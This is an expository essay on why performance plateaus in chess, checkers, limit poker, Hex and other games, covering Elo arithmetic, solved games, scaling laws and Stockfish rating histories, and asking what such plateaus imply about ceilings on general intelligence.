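# What plateaus in narrow superhuman domains reveal about general intelligence ceilings

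## What a plateau is, and five things that can cause one

Computer programs now match or beat the best humans at a number of narrow tasks. A narrow task has one fixed goal and an agreed way of keeping score, such as winning at chess or Go, or predicting the folded shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) counts about four decades from chess programs that played like beginners to programs that could beat Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Chess programs kept improving afterwards, but in chess and several other tasks where machines overtook people, measured progress has since slowed, and each further gain takes more computing power.

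People draw opposite conclusions from this. A January 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses the chess record to cast doubt on an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines designs a better one. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further in a post claiming that intelligence itself has an "optimality bound". Towell quotes and disputes that post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Others answer that a game has a best possible result, so a program that gets close to it has little room left to improve because of a limit in the game, not a limit on intelligence.

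A plateau is a stretch in which measured performance rises much more slowly than before, although effort or resources keep growing. The condition about effort matters because scores also flatten when people lose interest in a problem. In the online discussion of *Why I'm sceptical of foom* ("foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff in AI ability), one commenter asks whether anyone checked how near the ceiling was in chess before research slowed down.

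Headroom is the distance between the best present performance and the best possible one. In a board game, the best possible performance is perfect play, which means never making a move that gives up the best result the position allows. Many ten-year-olds play noughts and crosses perfectly, so they have no headroom in that game. A perfect player doesn't always choose the moves that are hardest for an opponent to answer. In a drawn position, a perfect player may pick any move that keeps the draw, including one that makes it easy for a weak opponent to draw too.

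### The Elo rating, and why it has no top

Much of the evidence about games comes as Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player should on average score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game. Take a lead of 200 points. The exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should collect 76% of the points. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. (For this reason the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, uses the phrase "points expectation" and avoids "win probability".) After each game or tournament the rating moves up or down in proportion to the gap between the actual score and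 the expected one, until the two roughly agree.

The formula uses only the rating difference d, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change its predictions. The international chess federation, FIDE, did something a little like this in March 2024, when it raised its lower ratings all at once. According to the University at Buffalo notes, a player rated 1000 moved to 1400 and a player rated 1500 moved to 1700, though nobody had become better at chess. In the same notes, ratings on the website Chess.com are more than 200 points above FIDE's for comparable players. So a rating means something only within the pool of players who earned their ratings against each other, and comparisons across pools need care. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* compares the 3700 rating of Stockfish, a leading chess program, with the human record of 2882.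 The formula would give the program about 99% of the points for that gap. Because the two ratings come from different pools, this is a fair indication of who would win but a poor basis for any finer comparison.

The scale also has no built-in maximum. When a player wins every game, FIDE's rating regulations (2023) call the corresponding rating difference "necessarily indeterminate" and record it as 800 for convenience, though 8,000 would fit the results equally well. Even below a perfect score, the size of a large lead depends on the curve used. A 99% score corresponds to a lead of about 800 points under the formula above but 677 in FIDE's table, which follows a slightly different curve. Playing strength in chess may well have a limit (perfect players could never beat each other, which is why *Why I'm sceptical of foom* rules out a chess engine with a million Elo points), but the scale doesn't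 show where that limit is. A flattening rating curve alone therefore doesn't show how much room for improvement remains.

Elo ratings can also hide compound growth. Rearranging the formula shows that the ratio of points won to points lost equals 10^(d/400), so every 400 rating points multiply that ratio by ten. Princeton CITP emphasizes that chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for thirty years while computing power grew exponentially, and calls the gain in output "merely linear". Grace puts the gain from doubling a chess program's hardware at 30 to 60 rating points. At 50, each doubling multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent by about 1.33. On a rating chart, that looks like a modest gain from an enormous increase in computing power, but on a chart of the ratio it is compound growth. Which chart is right depends on what the points are worth to somebody,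 which the rating system doesn't measure.

### Five causes

When a curve flattens although people keep pushing, at least five different things may be going on.

- Task limit: performance has reached the best possible result, or nearly. Someone who never loses at noughts and crosses cannot get better at it.
- Information limit: the available data do not determine the answer any better. However long you think about a fair coin, you'll call half the tosses wrong.
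- Measurement limit: performance may still be improving, but the yardstick no longer registers it. Two children with full marks in the same spelling test may be very unequal spellers.
- Method limit: the present technique has stopped improving, while another could go further. A two-finger typist levels off, and lessons in touch-typing would get the same person moving again.
- Intelligence limit: a better result exists and the information suffices, but no system that anyone could build would find it. A file locked with a long random password is close to this. The file itself confirms a correct guess, and there are far too many guesses for any computer to get through.

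The information limit is the one people most often mistake for a limit on intelligence, because in both cases a capable system stops improving. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in most real-world domains because the supply of reliable information is limited. It gives the example of crime, where no system can predict which person will commit which offence at which moment because nobody has the necessary data on people's feelings and circumstances. That seems right, but an information limit is defined by the data available, so a new instrument or experiment can move it without anyone becoming more intelligent.

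### Telling the causes apart

The first question is whether anybody knows the best possible score. If a proof or a complete calculation gives it, we can subtract the current score to find the headroom and establish whether the task itself is the limit. A scale that stops at 100% is weaker evidence, because some of the official answers may be wrong, which would put the best honest score below 100%.

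The next check is to use a harder or larger test. If it separates systems that had looked equal, the old plateau was a measurement limit. In chess, ordinary games against humans leave no room to measure improvement in an engine that wins almost all of them, so handicap games remove some of the engine's pieces. According to the article on Stockfish, the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in November 2020 despite starting two pawns down.

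Better data and better methods tend to arrive together, but they need to be tested separately to show which was limiting performance. If the old method improves with the new data, information was the constraint. If a new method improves with the old data, the method was the constraint. If only the combination helps, both were. Another simple check is to spend more computing power on the same method and data. If performance still rises, the task has room for improvement and the data still has useful information, but further gains take much more computing power. If performance doesn't rise, the check doesn't show which limit is responsible.

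*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also near the highest level the test appears to allow. If the scores are inseparable but not near that level, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may well end. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise expected from a test of that size, and finds high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Larger tests showed less saturation, as one would expect if measurement limits account for a good part of the pattern.

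The figure of 29, however, depends on how the noise is estimated. To stop a few huge tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions in this estimate. A test of 10,000 questions therefore counts as one of 100, and the uncertainty on a score of 90% grows from 0.3 to 3 percentage points. Using the actual number of questions leaves the ranking of the benchmarks much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same one of the five grades of saturation. Most of the others move to a neighbouring grade. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count. Akhtar and colleagues also use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a high value on their index doesn't by itself show whether the task is finished or the method is stuck.

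None of these checks detects an intelligence limit directly. To establish one, you would have to show that a better result exists, that the data suffice to find it, and that every system anyone could build would miss it. The last condition covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Experiments can't test those, so the argument would have to come from mathematics, in particular from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. Princeton CITP acknowledges that whether designing better machines brings diminishing returns, as chess does, is also an open question in complexity theory. Until such an argument exists, people stuck at a plateau, whether in Go or in programming, can't tell a method limit from an intelligence limit, because in both cases they know only that nothing they have tried works.

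### Three meanings of a general intelligence ceiling

A general intelligence ceiling is an upper bound on how capable a system can become across all tasks rather than one. Writers use this phrase and similar ones for three different claims.

One is that no possible agent does better: call it a ceiling on possible agents. In a formal sense such a ceiling exists. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of an agent π as

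Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate, V is the reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments thus count for more than complicated ones. The reward in any environment is at most 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1, so the total has an upper bound. Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest total, AIXI, in work that includes *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Roughly, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the best expected reward. The catch is that no computer can run it, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out. The same paper notes that one may shrink the set of environments and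 keep the definition, which makes the best possible score in a single game a small special case of the general ceiling. None of this gives any idea how far below AIXI the best humans are.

A ceiling on buildable agents, by contrast, is the best performance that any agent we could actually build can reach. It depends on physics, cost and computing time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* moves closer to this kind of ceiling with AIXItl, a version of AIXI that outperforms any other agent limited to a program of length l and a computing time t. AIXItl still isn't a practical design, because the number of candidate programs doubles with every extra bit of length. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats AIXI-like "Universal AI" as the far end of a continuum and leaves open whether actual systems will level off near the human level.

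Nearly everyone agrees that growth must stop somewhere, but they disagree about how high. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the standard equation for growth that levels off, in which capability A increases at the rate kA − kA²/K. K is the height of the plateau and may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. When A is a hundredth of K, the second term reduces growth by only 1%. Measurements taken low on the curve therefore show almost no sign of the plateau, which ought to worry anyone who uses them to predict either continued growth or a plateau.

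Finally, there's a ceiling on outcomes, where more intelligent agents exist or could exist but the extra intelligence no longer changes what happens. If a grandmaster and Stockfish each played a hundred games against a novice, both would win nearly all of them, even though Stockfish is much stronger. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a similar claim about the world at large. So does a 2023 essay from Understanding AI, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, which imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after twenty textbooks and gains next to nothing from another 180, because they don't contain the knowledge that lies beyond it.

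Where such a ceiling lies depends on the situation and partly on the agent. When the grandmaster plays Stockfish, the difference in skill between them decides every game. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Understanding AI interviewed for the essay, made a similar point in reply: a smarter designer could choose designs that work despite the missing measurements, and so would need less trial and error. He may be right, but no one knows how often such designs exist.

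Three of the five causes of a plateau impose one of these ceilings. A task limit is a ceiling on how well any possible agent can do on that one task. An information limit is a ceiling on outcomes until someone collects more data, because further reasoning can't improve them before then. Only an intelligence limit is a ceiling on the agents that can be built, and it also applies only to the task in question. Measurement limits and method limits can make the curve look flat, but they aren't ceilings on intelligence in any of these senses.

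## Solved games: checkers, limit poker and Hex

For a few games, researchers have worked out the best possible result, so we can calculate how much room for improvement remains instead of guessing from the shape of a performance curve. These games show what a plateau looks like when the task itself is the only limit.

A solution to a game can be ultra-weak, weak or strong. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play but no way of achieving it. In Hex, for example, the first player can always win, but on large boards nobody knows how. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures this result from the starting position. A strong solution does the same for every legal position, including those that only bad play could reach. A weak solution is enough to set the ceiling, because a player can do better than the result it guarantees only if the opponent makes a mistake.

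### Checkers and Othello

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that checkers on the usual 8×8 board is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, far too many to examine them all, so they searched forward from the start of the game and backward from its end.

The team also worked backwards from the end of the game, starting with every position that has a single piece on the board, which is a win for whoever owns the piece. Play from any two-piece position either leads to a one-piece position, whose value they already knew, or repeats without end, which is a draw. Three-piece positions reduce to two-piece positions in the same way, and so on. The team continued up to ten pieces and stored a win, loss or draw for each of 39 trillion positions. Computing the tables up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996. In 2001, the team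 recomputed them in a month on newer machines.

A search program worked forward from the opening until every line that mattered reached the tables. Players must capture when they can in checkers, so the board empties quickly. The search could also skip most lines, because proving that White can avoid losing requires an answer to every move Black might make, but only one good answer to each. It was impossible to tell in advance which lines the proof would need, so the program started by counting a position as a win if Chinook, the team's own checkers player, scored it above some threshold. When a proof succeeded on that assumption, the program raised the threshold and tried again, until only real wins counted. The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions, about one in five million of the total.

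The resulting program can't lose with either colour. But it may fail to win when the opponent blunders, because proving that the game is a draw doesn't require finding those wins.

Results at the top had flattened well before the proof. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. He narrowly beat Chinook in 1992, and their 1994 rematch began with six draws before he withdrew through illness, according to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*. The same article reports that Chinook's programmers were getting diminishing returns from deeper search. Ten years after the rematch, two stronger programs, Cake and KingsRow, played a match that ended with three wins for Cake, one for KingsRow and 630 draws, according to The Checker Maven's *New Release of KingsRow* (2004). By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about one rating point.

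In 2004 nobody could be sure whether those 630 draws came from nearly perfect play or from two programs with the same blind spots. The proof made nearly perfect play the much more likely explanation. Grandmasters had believed for decades that checkers was a draw, and Schaeffer and colleagues found only unimportant errors in published human analysis when they compared it with the proof's main lines. So the ceiling in checkers lies just above the best human, because the game is small enough for a very good human to come close to exhausting it.

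Even so, checkers programs went on improving. In *10-Piece Endgame Database Now Available*, a June 2007 interview in The Checker Maven, KingsRow's programmer Ed Gilbert says that his ten-piece tables had greatly increased its playing strength. Cake's programmer later described a new way of evaluating positions that had made his program stronger again (Fierz, in *Computer Checkers / Pattern based evaluations*). Programs that already draw almost every game can still improve, probably because competitive checkers isn't quite the task that the proof settles. Tournaments pick the first three moves at random, since players find the standard start boring, and some of those openings are bad for one side. (One of the 19 openings in the proof is a forced loss.) An engine with little time per move can still make mistakes from those openings, while Schaeffer's program may need a couple of minutes to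 work out a line it hasn't stored.

Sixteen years after checkers was solved, the preprint *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reported that Othello is also a draw, as expert players had predicted. The game has about 10^28 positions, twenty million times as many as checkers. Takizawa used an existing program, Edax, to estimate which positions with 36 empty squares a proof would need, then solved those exactly with a modified version of Edax on a supercomputer. Whenever an exact value contradicted an estimate, the procedure added more positions to solve, until the proof needed no more. He had to search far fewer positions than earlier researchers had predicted.

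### Heads-up limit hold'em

Unlike checkers players, who see the whole board, poker players can't see each other's cards, and luck decides individual hands. Even the best possible player therefore loses many hands, so perfect play in poker has to be defined by average results.

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, studied the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can expect to win more by changing only their own strategy. When one player's gain is the other's loss, each player's average winnings are the same in every equilibrium, and this amount is called the value of the game. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average winnings fall below that value against the most damaging opponent. A strategy with zero exploitability is perfect in the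 sense that no opponent can push its average below the value of the game. Exploitability is therefore much better than an Elo rating for studying performance ceilings, because it directly measures how much room for improvement remains and doesn't depend on which other players are in the pool.

Their method, CFR+, is a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. Regret is what a player lost by not following the fixed plan that turned out best. The program plays against itself and tallies, for every action at every decision point, how much better that action would have done than what the program did. It then chooses among the actions with positive tallies, with probabilities proportional to those tallies. If the tallies for a hand are +3 for calling, +1 for raising and −2 for folding, the program calls three-quarters of the time, raises one-quarter of the time and never folds. If both players'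 average regret shrinks towards zero, neither could have gained much by playing differently, which is what it means to be near an equilibrium.

The plus sign in CFR+ means that a tally never drops below zero, a small change with a large effect. In the example, folding would stand at 0 instead of −2, so CFR+ would start folding some of the time as soon as folding proved useful. Ordinary regret minimisation would not do so until the tally had risen back above zero.

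After 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, the exploitability was down to 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game (the big blind is the unit of stakes). Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved at this level, based on what an ideal opponent could win in a lifetime of play. Playing 200 games an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years comes to about 61 million games. Luck moves the result of one game by about 5 big blinds either way, and the average over 61 million games by about 0.0006. With an edge of a thousandth of a big blind per game, the ideal opponent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of being behind at the end. Being the dealer is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths per game under perfect play, roughly ninety times the remaining exploitability.

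This ceiling already includes an information limit, because the value of the game is what players can achieve without seeing each other's cards. The ceiling applies only to the result a player can guarantee. Someone who studied a weak opponent's habits could take more money from that opponent than the near-perfect strategy does, but would become exploitable.

Early attempts to solve limit hold'em ran into limits of method that people could have mistaken for more fundamental ones. The earliest method listed every complete plan that a player could follow and solved the resulting table. Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and 288 decision points, has more than 10^86 such plans, so the method failed almost at once. Rewriting the problem so that its size grew with the number of decision points allowed researchers to solve a game with nearly four million of them in 2005. Regret minimisation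 raised that to 38 billion by 2012. The full game has about 14 trillion after removing duplicates that differ only by symmetry. In the late 1990s Koller and Pfeffer, who worked on the second of these methods, thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. Two-player limit hold'em is the smallest form that people play competitively, so its solution doesn't fully refute them. But they were experts who knew the best methods of the day, and although those methods did get stuck, they didn't foresee the next one.

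### Hex on seven boards

Checkers and poker show where progress has to end, but not how performance changes as it approaches that limit. Studying that change requires many players of different strengths, all made by the same method, in a game whose ceiling is known. Jones (2021) created such a set of players for Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*.

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size. Jones used every size from 3×3 to 9×9 and stopped there because the program MoHex can play perfectly up to 9×9. He set MoHex's rating to zero on each board. Elo scales normally have no maximum, but no player can rate above zero on this one because MoHex plays perfectly.

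Jones trained the players with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game without human examples. A neural network proposes moves, and a search program looks ahead from them to find better ones. The network then trains on the better moves, which improves the next search. This cycle starts from random play and repeats. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had every snapshot play every other snapshot on the same board 1,024 times. For each amount of training computation, he then took the best rating any snapshot had reached.

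On every board the result had the same form. Ratings stay at the level of random play for a while, then climb in a straight line by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training, and then go flat at zero. Jones summarises all seven boards in one formula:

rating = 510 · log10(training operations) − 430 · board width − 4400

The formula applies only between a lower limit of random play and an upper limit of zero. The table gives the ratings it predicts on three of the boards.

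| Training operations | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | −430 | −1,290 | −1,860 (random play) |
| 10^13 | 0 | −780 | −1,640 |
| 10^14 | 0 | −270 | −1,130 |
| 10^15 | 0 | 0 | −620 |
| 10^16 | 0 | 0 | −110 |
| 10^17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the 5×5 board, AlphaZero improves quickly up to 10^13 operations and then stops, however much longer it trains. On the 9×9 board, the same method is barely better than random play at that point, and it goes on gaining 500 points with each tenfold increase in operations until it is close to perfect. A larger board therefore raises the level at which progress stops, without any change in the method. Somebody who had seen only the 5×5 results might well mistake the plateau for a limit of AlphaZero itself. Fabien Letouzey, who writes programs for draughts (the family of games that includes checkers), has found something similar in practice. He says in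 the discussion Fierz started that 8×8 is too small for computers in both draughts and Othello, because the search that prepares the opening runs straight into the endgame and skips the middle of the game, and that 10×10 "feels just right" to him.

The slope of the performance curve doesn't show how close the plateau is, because it is equally steep on a board where perfect play is near and on one where it is far away. Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, as it might if the network suddenly learned a key idea, but it climbed smoothly. Extending the straight line for the 9×9 board to 10^17 operations gives a rating of +400, which is impossible because perfect play is rated zero. How abruptly the curve flattens is less certain. Jones says that a smooth S-shaped curve fits the data about as well as straight lines with corners, and that he chose the straight lines because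 their numbers are easier to interpret.

Higher ceilings also take more training to reach. Each extra row and column multiplies the training needed for perfect play by about seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 multiplies it by more than 100,000. Even so, perfect play on 9×9 took only a little under three hours on one graphics card. Jones writes that the gap between random and perfect play widens by 500 points with each increase in board size, but his fitted formula gives 270. The smaller figure must be about right, since he puts the whole gap on the 9×9 board at around 2,000 points, and six increases of 500 would exceed that.

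Ratings in such a pool can mislead if some players beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Jones therefore repeated the analysis with games against a single strong opponent on each board. The results were noisier and the slope was 600 points instead of 510, but the shape was the same.

Jones mentions a toy model that might explain why playing strength climbs so regularly with computing power. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the computing power then wins two thirds of the time, which is close to what happens in Hex. The match is suggestive, but Jones says that for now it may be a coincidence. The toy model also leaves out the ceiling on play, which matters most here, because there is always a higher number to draw and no amount of computing power brings a player to the top.

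### Where the straight line breaks

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago (five in a row, on a board whose quarters rotate). They describe it as a power law in which, against a fixed opponent, the ratio of points won to points lost is proportional to training computation raised to a fixed power α. A gain of 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten, so each tenfold increase in training computation adds 400α points.

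They found α = 0.55 in both games, or 220 points per tenfold increase. For Jones's Hex players they calculate about 1.3, more than twice as steep, and they don't know why. The difference could come from the game, or from Jones making his networks deeper as well as wider, whereas they kept the depth fixed. The slope therefore varies even among small board games and players trained in much the same way.

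In Connect Four, the straight line holds until the agents come within ten rating points of a program that plays perfectly, which means they score at least 48.6% against it. The line then flattens, clearly because perfect play leaves no room for improvement. The line for Pentago also flattens, but the evidence that it has reached the same ceiling is a little weaker. The Pentago agents were measured against the best of the study's own agents, which was given ten times the usual search and a database of perfect moves for the first part of the game. Later in the game, that opponent could share the weaknesses of the agents it was used to measure. Below the ceiling, the lines are so regular that, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out, a developer can use them to work out in advance which network size will reach the highest rating on a given training budget.

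Neumann and Gros also found that ratings can fall below the scaling trend before agents reach perfect play. In one Connect Four experiment, they gave every agent the same amount of computation per move. Larger networks take longer to evaluate each position, so they could examine fewer positions. Ratings rose with network size at first, then fell below the trend because the largest networks could do hardly any search. On a chart, this resembles the flattening at perfect play. But the break came later when the agents had more computation per move, whereas no extra computation can improve on perfect play.

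## Chess engines

Chess has not been solved, so nobody knows exactly how far the best engine is from perfect play. Missing information, one of the five causes of a plateau, can't hold a chess engine back, because both players see the whole board and the rules fix the value of every position. A rating list alone is not enough to tell the other four causes apart.

### Stockfish's ratings since 2016

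The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the releases of Stockfish on one ordinary desktop processor, in games that start from a fixed set of balanced openings. Each side has 2 minutes 24 seconds plus about a second per move in the longest games, and eight seconds plus a fraction of a second per move in the shortest.

| Version | Release | Shortest games | Longest games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | 3032 | 3309 |
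| 9 | February 2018 | 3083 | 3397 |
| 10 | November 2018 | 3129 | 3393 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3440 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3530 |
| 14.1 | October 2021 | 3448 | 3606 |
| 16 | June 2023 | 3515 | 3621 |
| 17 | September 2024 | 3522 | 3638 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3665 |

In the longest games, Stockfish gained about 60 points a year from November 2016 to October 2021, and about 14 a year from then until January 2026. This slowdown is too large to be noise, though differences of a few points between neighbouring versions mean little.

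The developers' own figures are higher. They reported gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 17 over version 16, up to 46 for version 18 over 17, and up to 44 for version 19 over 18. On the Computer Chess Index, the first two of these steps are worth 17 and 27 points in the longest games. Version 19 came out on 5 September 2026, the date of the release build in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). It followed version 18 by only seven months, while the two earlier steps took 14 and 17 months. By the developers' measure, then, progress has if anything sped up. The 44-point figure still needs an outside check. CCRL, a group of independent testers, was only starting its games with version 19 when Banks (2026) posted its latest ratings in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*.

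Most of the disagreement probably comes from draws and from the openings that testers choose to avoid them, though "up to" also suggests that the developers quote their most favourable test.

### Draws and opening books

Top engines of similar strength now draw almost every game from balanced openings, according to the Stockfish FAQ. In its example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, the winner scores 58.5 points out of 100, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of about 60 rating points. Without the draws, the winner scores 19 out of 21, and the lead becomes about 391 rating points.

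Draws compress the scale in the same way near perfect play. Suppose an engine never beats a perfect player, draws 90% of the games and loses the other 10%. It scores 45%, so it sits only about 35 points below perfection. In general, if the engine loses a share q of the games and draws the rest, then

gap = 400 · log10((1 + q) / (1 − q))

An engine that loses half its games to a perfect player and draws the rest is rated 191 Elo points below it, while one that loses a single game in a hundred is 3.5 points below. Cutting losses from one game in ten to one in a hundred adds only 31 points. An engine's rating curve would therefore flatten even if the engine kept removing errors at a steady rate.

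To see differences between strong engines, testers start games from positions in which one side is clearly better. Stockfish's developers scale its evaluations so that an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Near that value, a small error by either side can turn a win into a draw or the reverse. The engines play each opening once with each colour, so that neither benefits from the bias. An engine that wins with the better side and draws with the worse one wins the pair 1.5 to 0.5.

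The choice of openings greatly affects the measured gain. Stockfish's developers played version 17 against version 14 from both kinds of opening, with a minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. Version 17 led by 72 points from balanced openings, close to its 75-point lead on the Computer Chess Index, and by 164 from unbalanced ones. Over the three years between the releases, that is 23 or 52 points a year. A good part of the slowdown after 2021 therefore comes from testing in positions where nearly every game ends in a draw. Unbalanced openings would have enlarged the earlier gains too, though probably by less, since engines drew less often then.

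The gaps of 72 and 164 measure different things, and neither is the true gap. The 72 describes ordinary chess, where better moves now seldom change the result, as happens when an engine nears a task limit. The 164 shows that newer versions still play better moves than older ones, which balanced openings mostly hide. One participant in *ELO rating*, an anonymous discussion on the chess site Lichess, claims that the developers dropped balanced openings from their regular progress tests in June 2023 because decisive games had become so rare that the tests wasted computing time.

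The organisers of TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship, also choose biased openings. They expect closely matched engines on fast hardware to draw nearly 90% of their games without such openings. They point out that if 95 games of a 100-game final were drawn, the champion might have won by three wins to two, which would be mostly luck. They aimed for 65 to 80% draws in the final. In the June 2025 final between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, only 47% of games were drawn, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). The engines surely hadn't become worse at defending, so the openings must have been harder to defend.

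Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents and the starting positions. In Banks's post, Stockfish 18 has a rating of 4093 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, and 3829 on a list for Chess324, another set of starting positions. In both, its closest rival, Reckless, is within eight points. Several engines might be bunched at the top because they are all close to perfect play, or because they all use similar methods. They do share some training material, since Stockfish's developers train its network on evaluations produced by Leela.

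### The neural network of 2020

A chess engine looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and scores the position at the end of each one. Until August 2020, Stockfish calculated these scores with a formula written and tuned by hand, which covered factors such as material and king safety. Its developers then introduced a small neural network that had learned to score positions from examples. The network takes less than a millionth of a second per position on an ordinary processor, so the engine can still examine millions of positions while choosing a move.

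On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish had gained 43 points in the longest games between February 2018 and January 2020, and for the first nine months of that period it had gained nothing. Version 12, the first release with the network, then added 90 points in under eight months. In the shortest games it added 168. Versions 11 and 12 ran on the same processor with the same amount of time, so the hand-written formula had been holding the engine back. That was a method limit. (The new method did need extra computing power beforehand, to train the network on graphics cards.)

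The stall before the jump was short, and ratings in the shortest games kept rising throughout, so progress in chess programming never stopped completely. But someone comparing Stockfish 9 and 10 in late 2018 could reasonably have thought that engines had little room left to improve at longer time controls. Engines were then at least 270 points below Stockfish's current rating on that list.

The gain also shows up in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) says he used to win by finding opening moves that engines had overlooked, and that neural networks have made such wins very hard to get. He won the 32nd world championship with two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error.

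### Doubling the thinking time

Another way to look for headroom is to play an engine against a copy of itself that has more time. If the slower copy wins games, the faster one must be making mistakes that more computation would avoid. In October 2021 the computer-chess website Rebel published such matches for eleven engines, with average thinking times from one to sixteen seconds per move. The table gives four of them, with the last column calculated from the scores and draw rates.

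| Engine | Approximate rating | Gain, 1 to 2 seconds | Gain, 8 to 16 seconds | Draws, 1 to 2 seconds | Draws, 8 to 16 seconds | Wins per loss, 1 to 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 112 | 39% | 44% | 3.6 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 54 | 65% | 76% | 6.1 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 24 | 76% | 92% | 4.1 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 24 | 84% | 89% | 5.2 |

An engine gains less from another doubling of its thinking time the stronger it is and the more time it already has. For Stockfish 14, the four doublings brought 38, 35, 15 and 24 points. The dip to 15 may well be chance, because the matches at longer times had fewer games. People usually mean this diminishing return when they say that chess engines are levelling off.

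The last column complicates that reading. With twice the time, Fruit won 3.6 games for each one it lost, and Stockfish 14 won 5.2. So in games that weren't drawn, the extra second helped the stronger engine at least as much. Stockfish gained fewer rating points because 84% of its games were draws, compared with 39% of Fruit's. The ratio is also an imperfect measure, since it would stay high even if decisive games became too rare to matter. But it does show that extra search was still improving Stockfish's moves.

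Rebel also had Stockfish 14 play against itself, with one copy taking one second per move and the other sixteen. The slower copy scored 66.8%, a lead of about 122 rating points, so an engine rated around 3550 still made many losing mistakes. According to Rebel, some people in the 1990s expected all games between top engines to end in draws once the engines could look 14 half-moves ahead. They were right that deeper search would produce more draws, but they greatly underestimated the depth needed. By 2021, Stockfish 14 was looking almost 29 half-moves ahead on a single processor core in the site's rating games and drawing 39% of them. On twenty cores, it looked 37 half-moves ahead and drew 61%.

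These experiments were small and used short thinking times and engines that are now five years old. We can't infer from them how much Stockfish 19 would gain from a doubling, but the gain is probably less than 24 points in games from balanced openings.

### Old engines on new computers

In the LessWrong post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) tried to separate the progress due to faster computers from the progress due to better programs by giving old engines more computing power. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. A good home computer of 2021 was only about eight times faster than one of 2013, and that speedup closed 189 rating points of the gap between the two engines.

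The 189 points are half the progress measured on CCRL's list, where engines meet many different opponents and the two versions were 379 points apart. They are less than a third of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's tests of new versions against old ones. As hippke notes, matches between versions of one program exaggerate progress, which is another reason why the developers' figures are higher than those of independent lists.

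For a longer comparison, hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, on a modern server against Stockfish 13. Rebel 6 drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it 941 ± 63 rating points behind. Its rating was 2415 on a 1994 Pentium, and the result implies a rating of about 2689 on the server. The 200-fold increase in computing power therefore added 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel 6 on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on the server.

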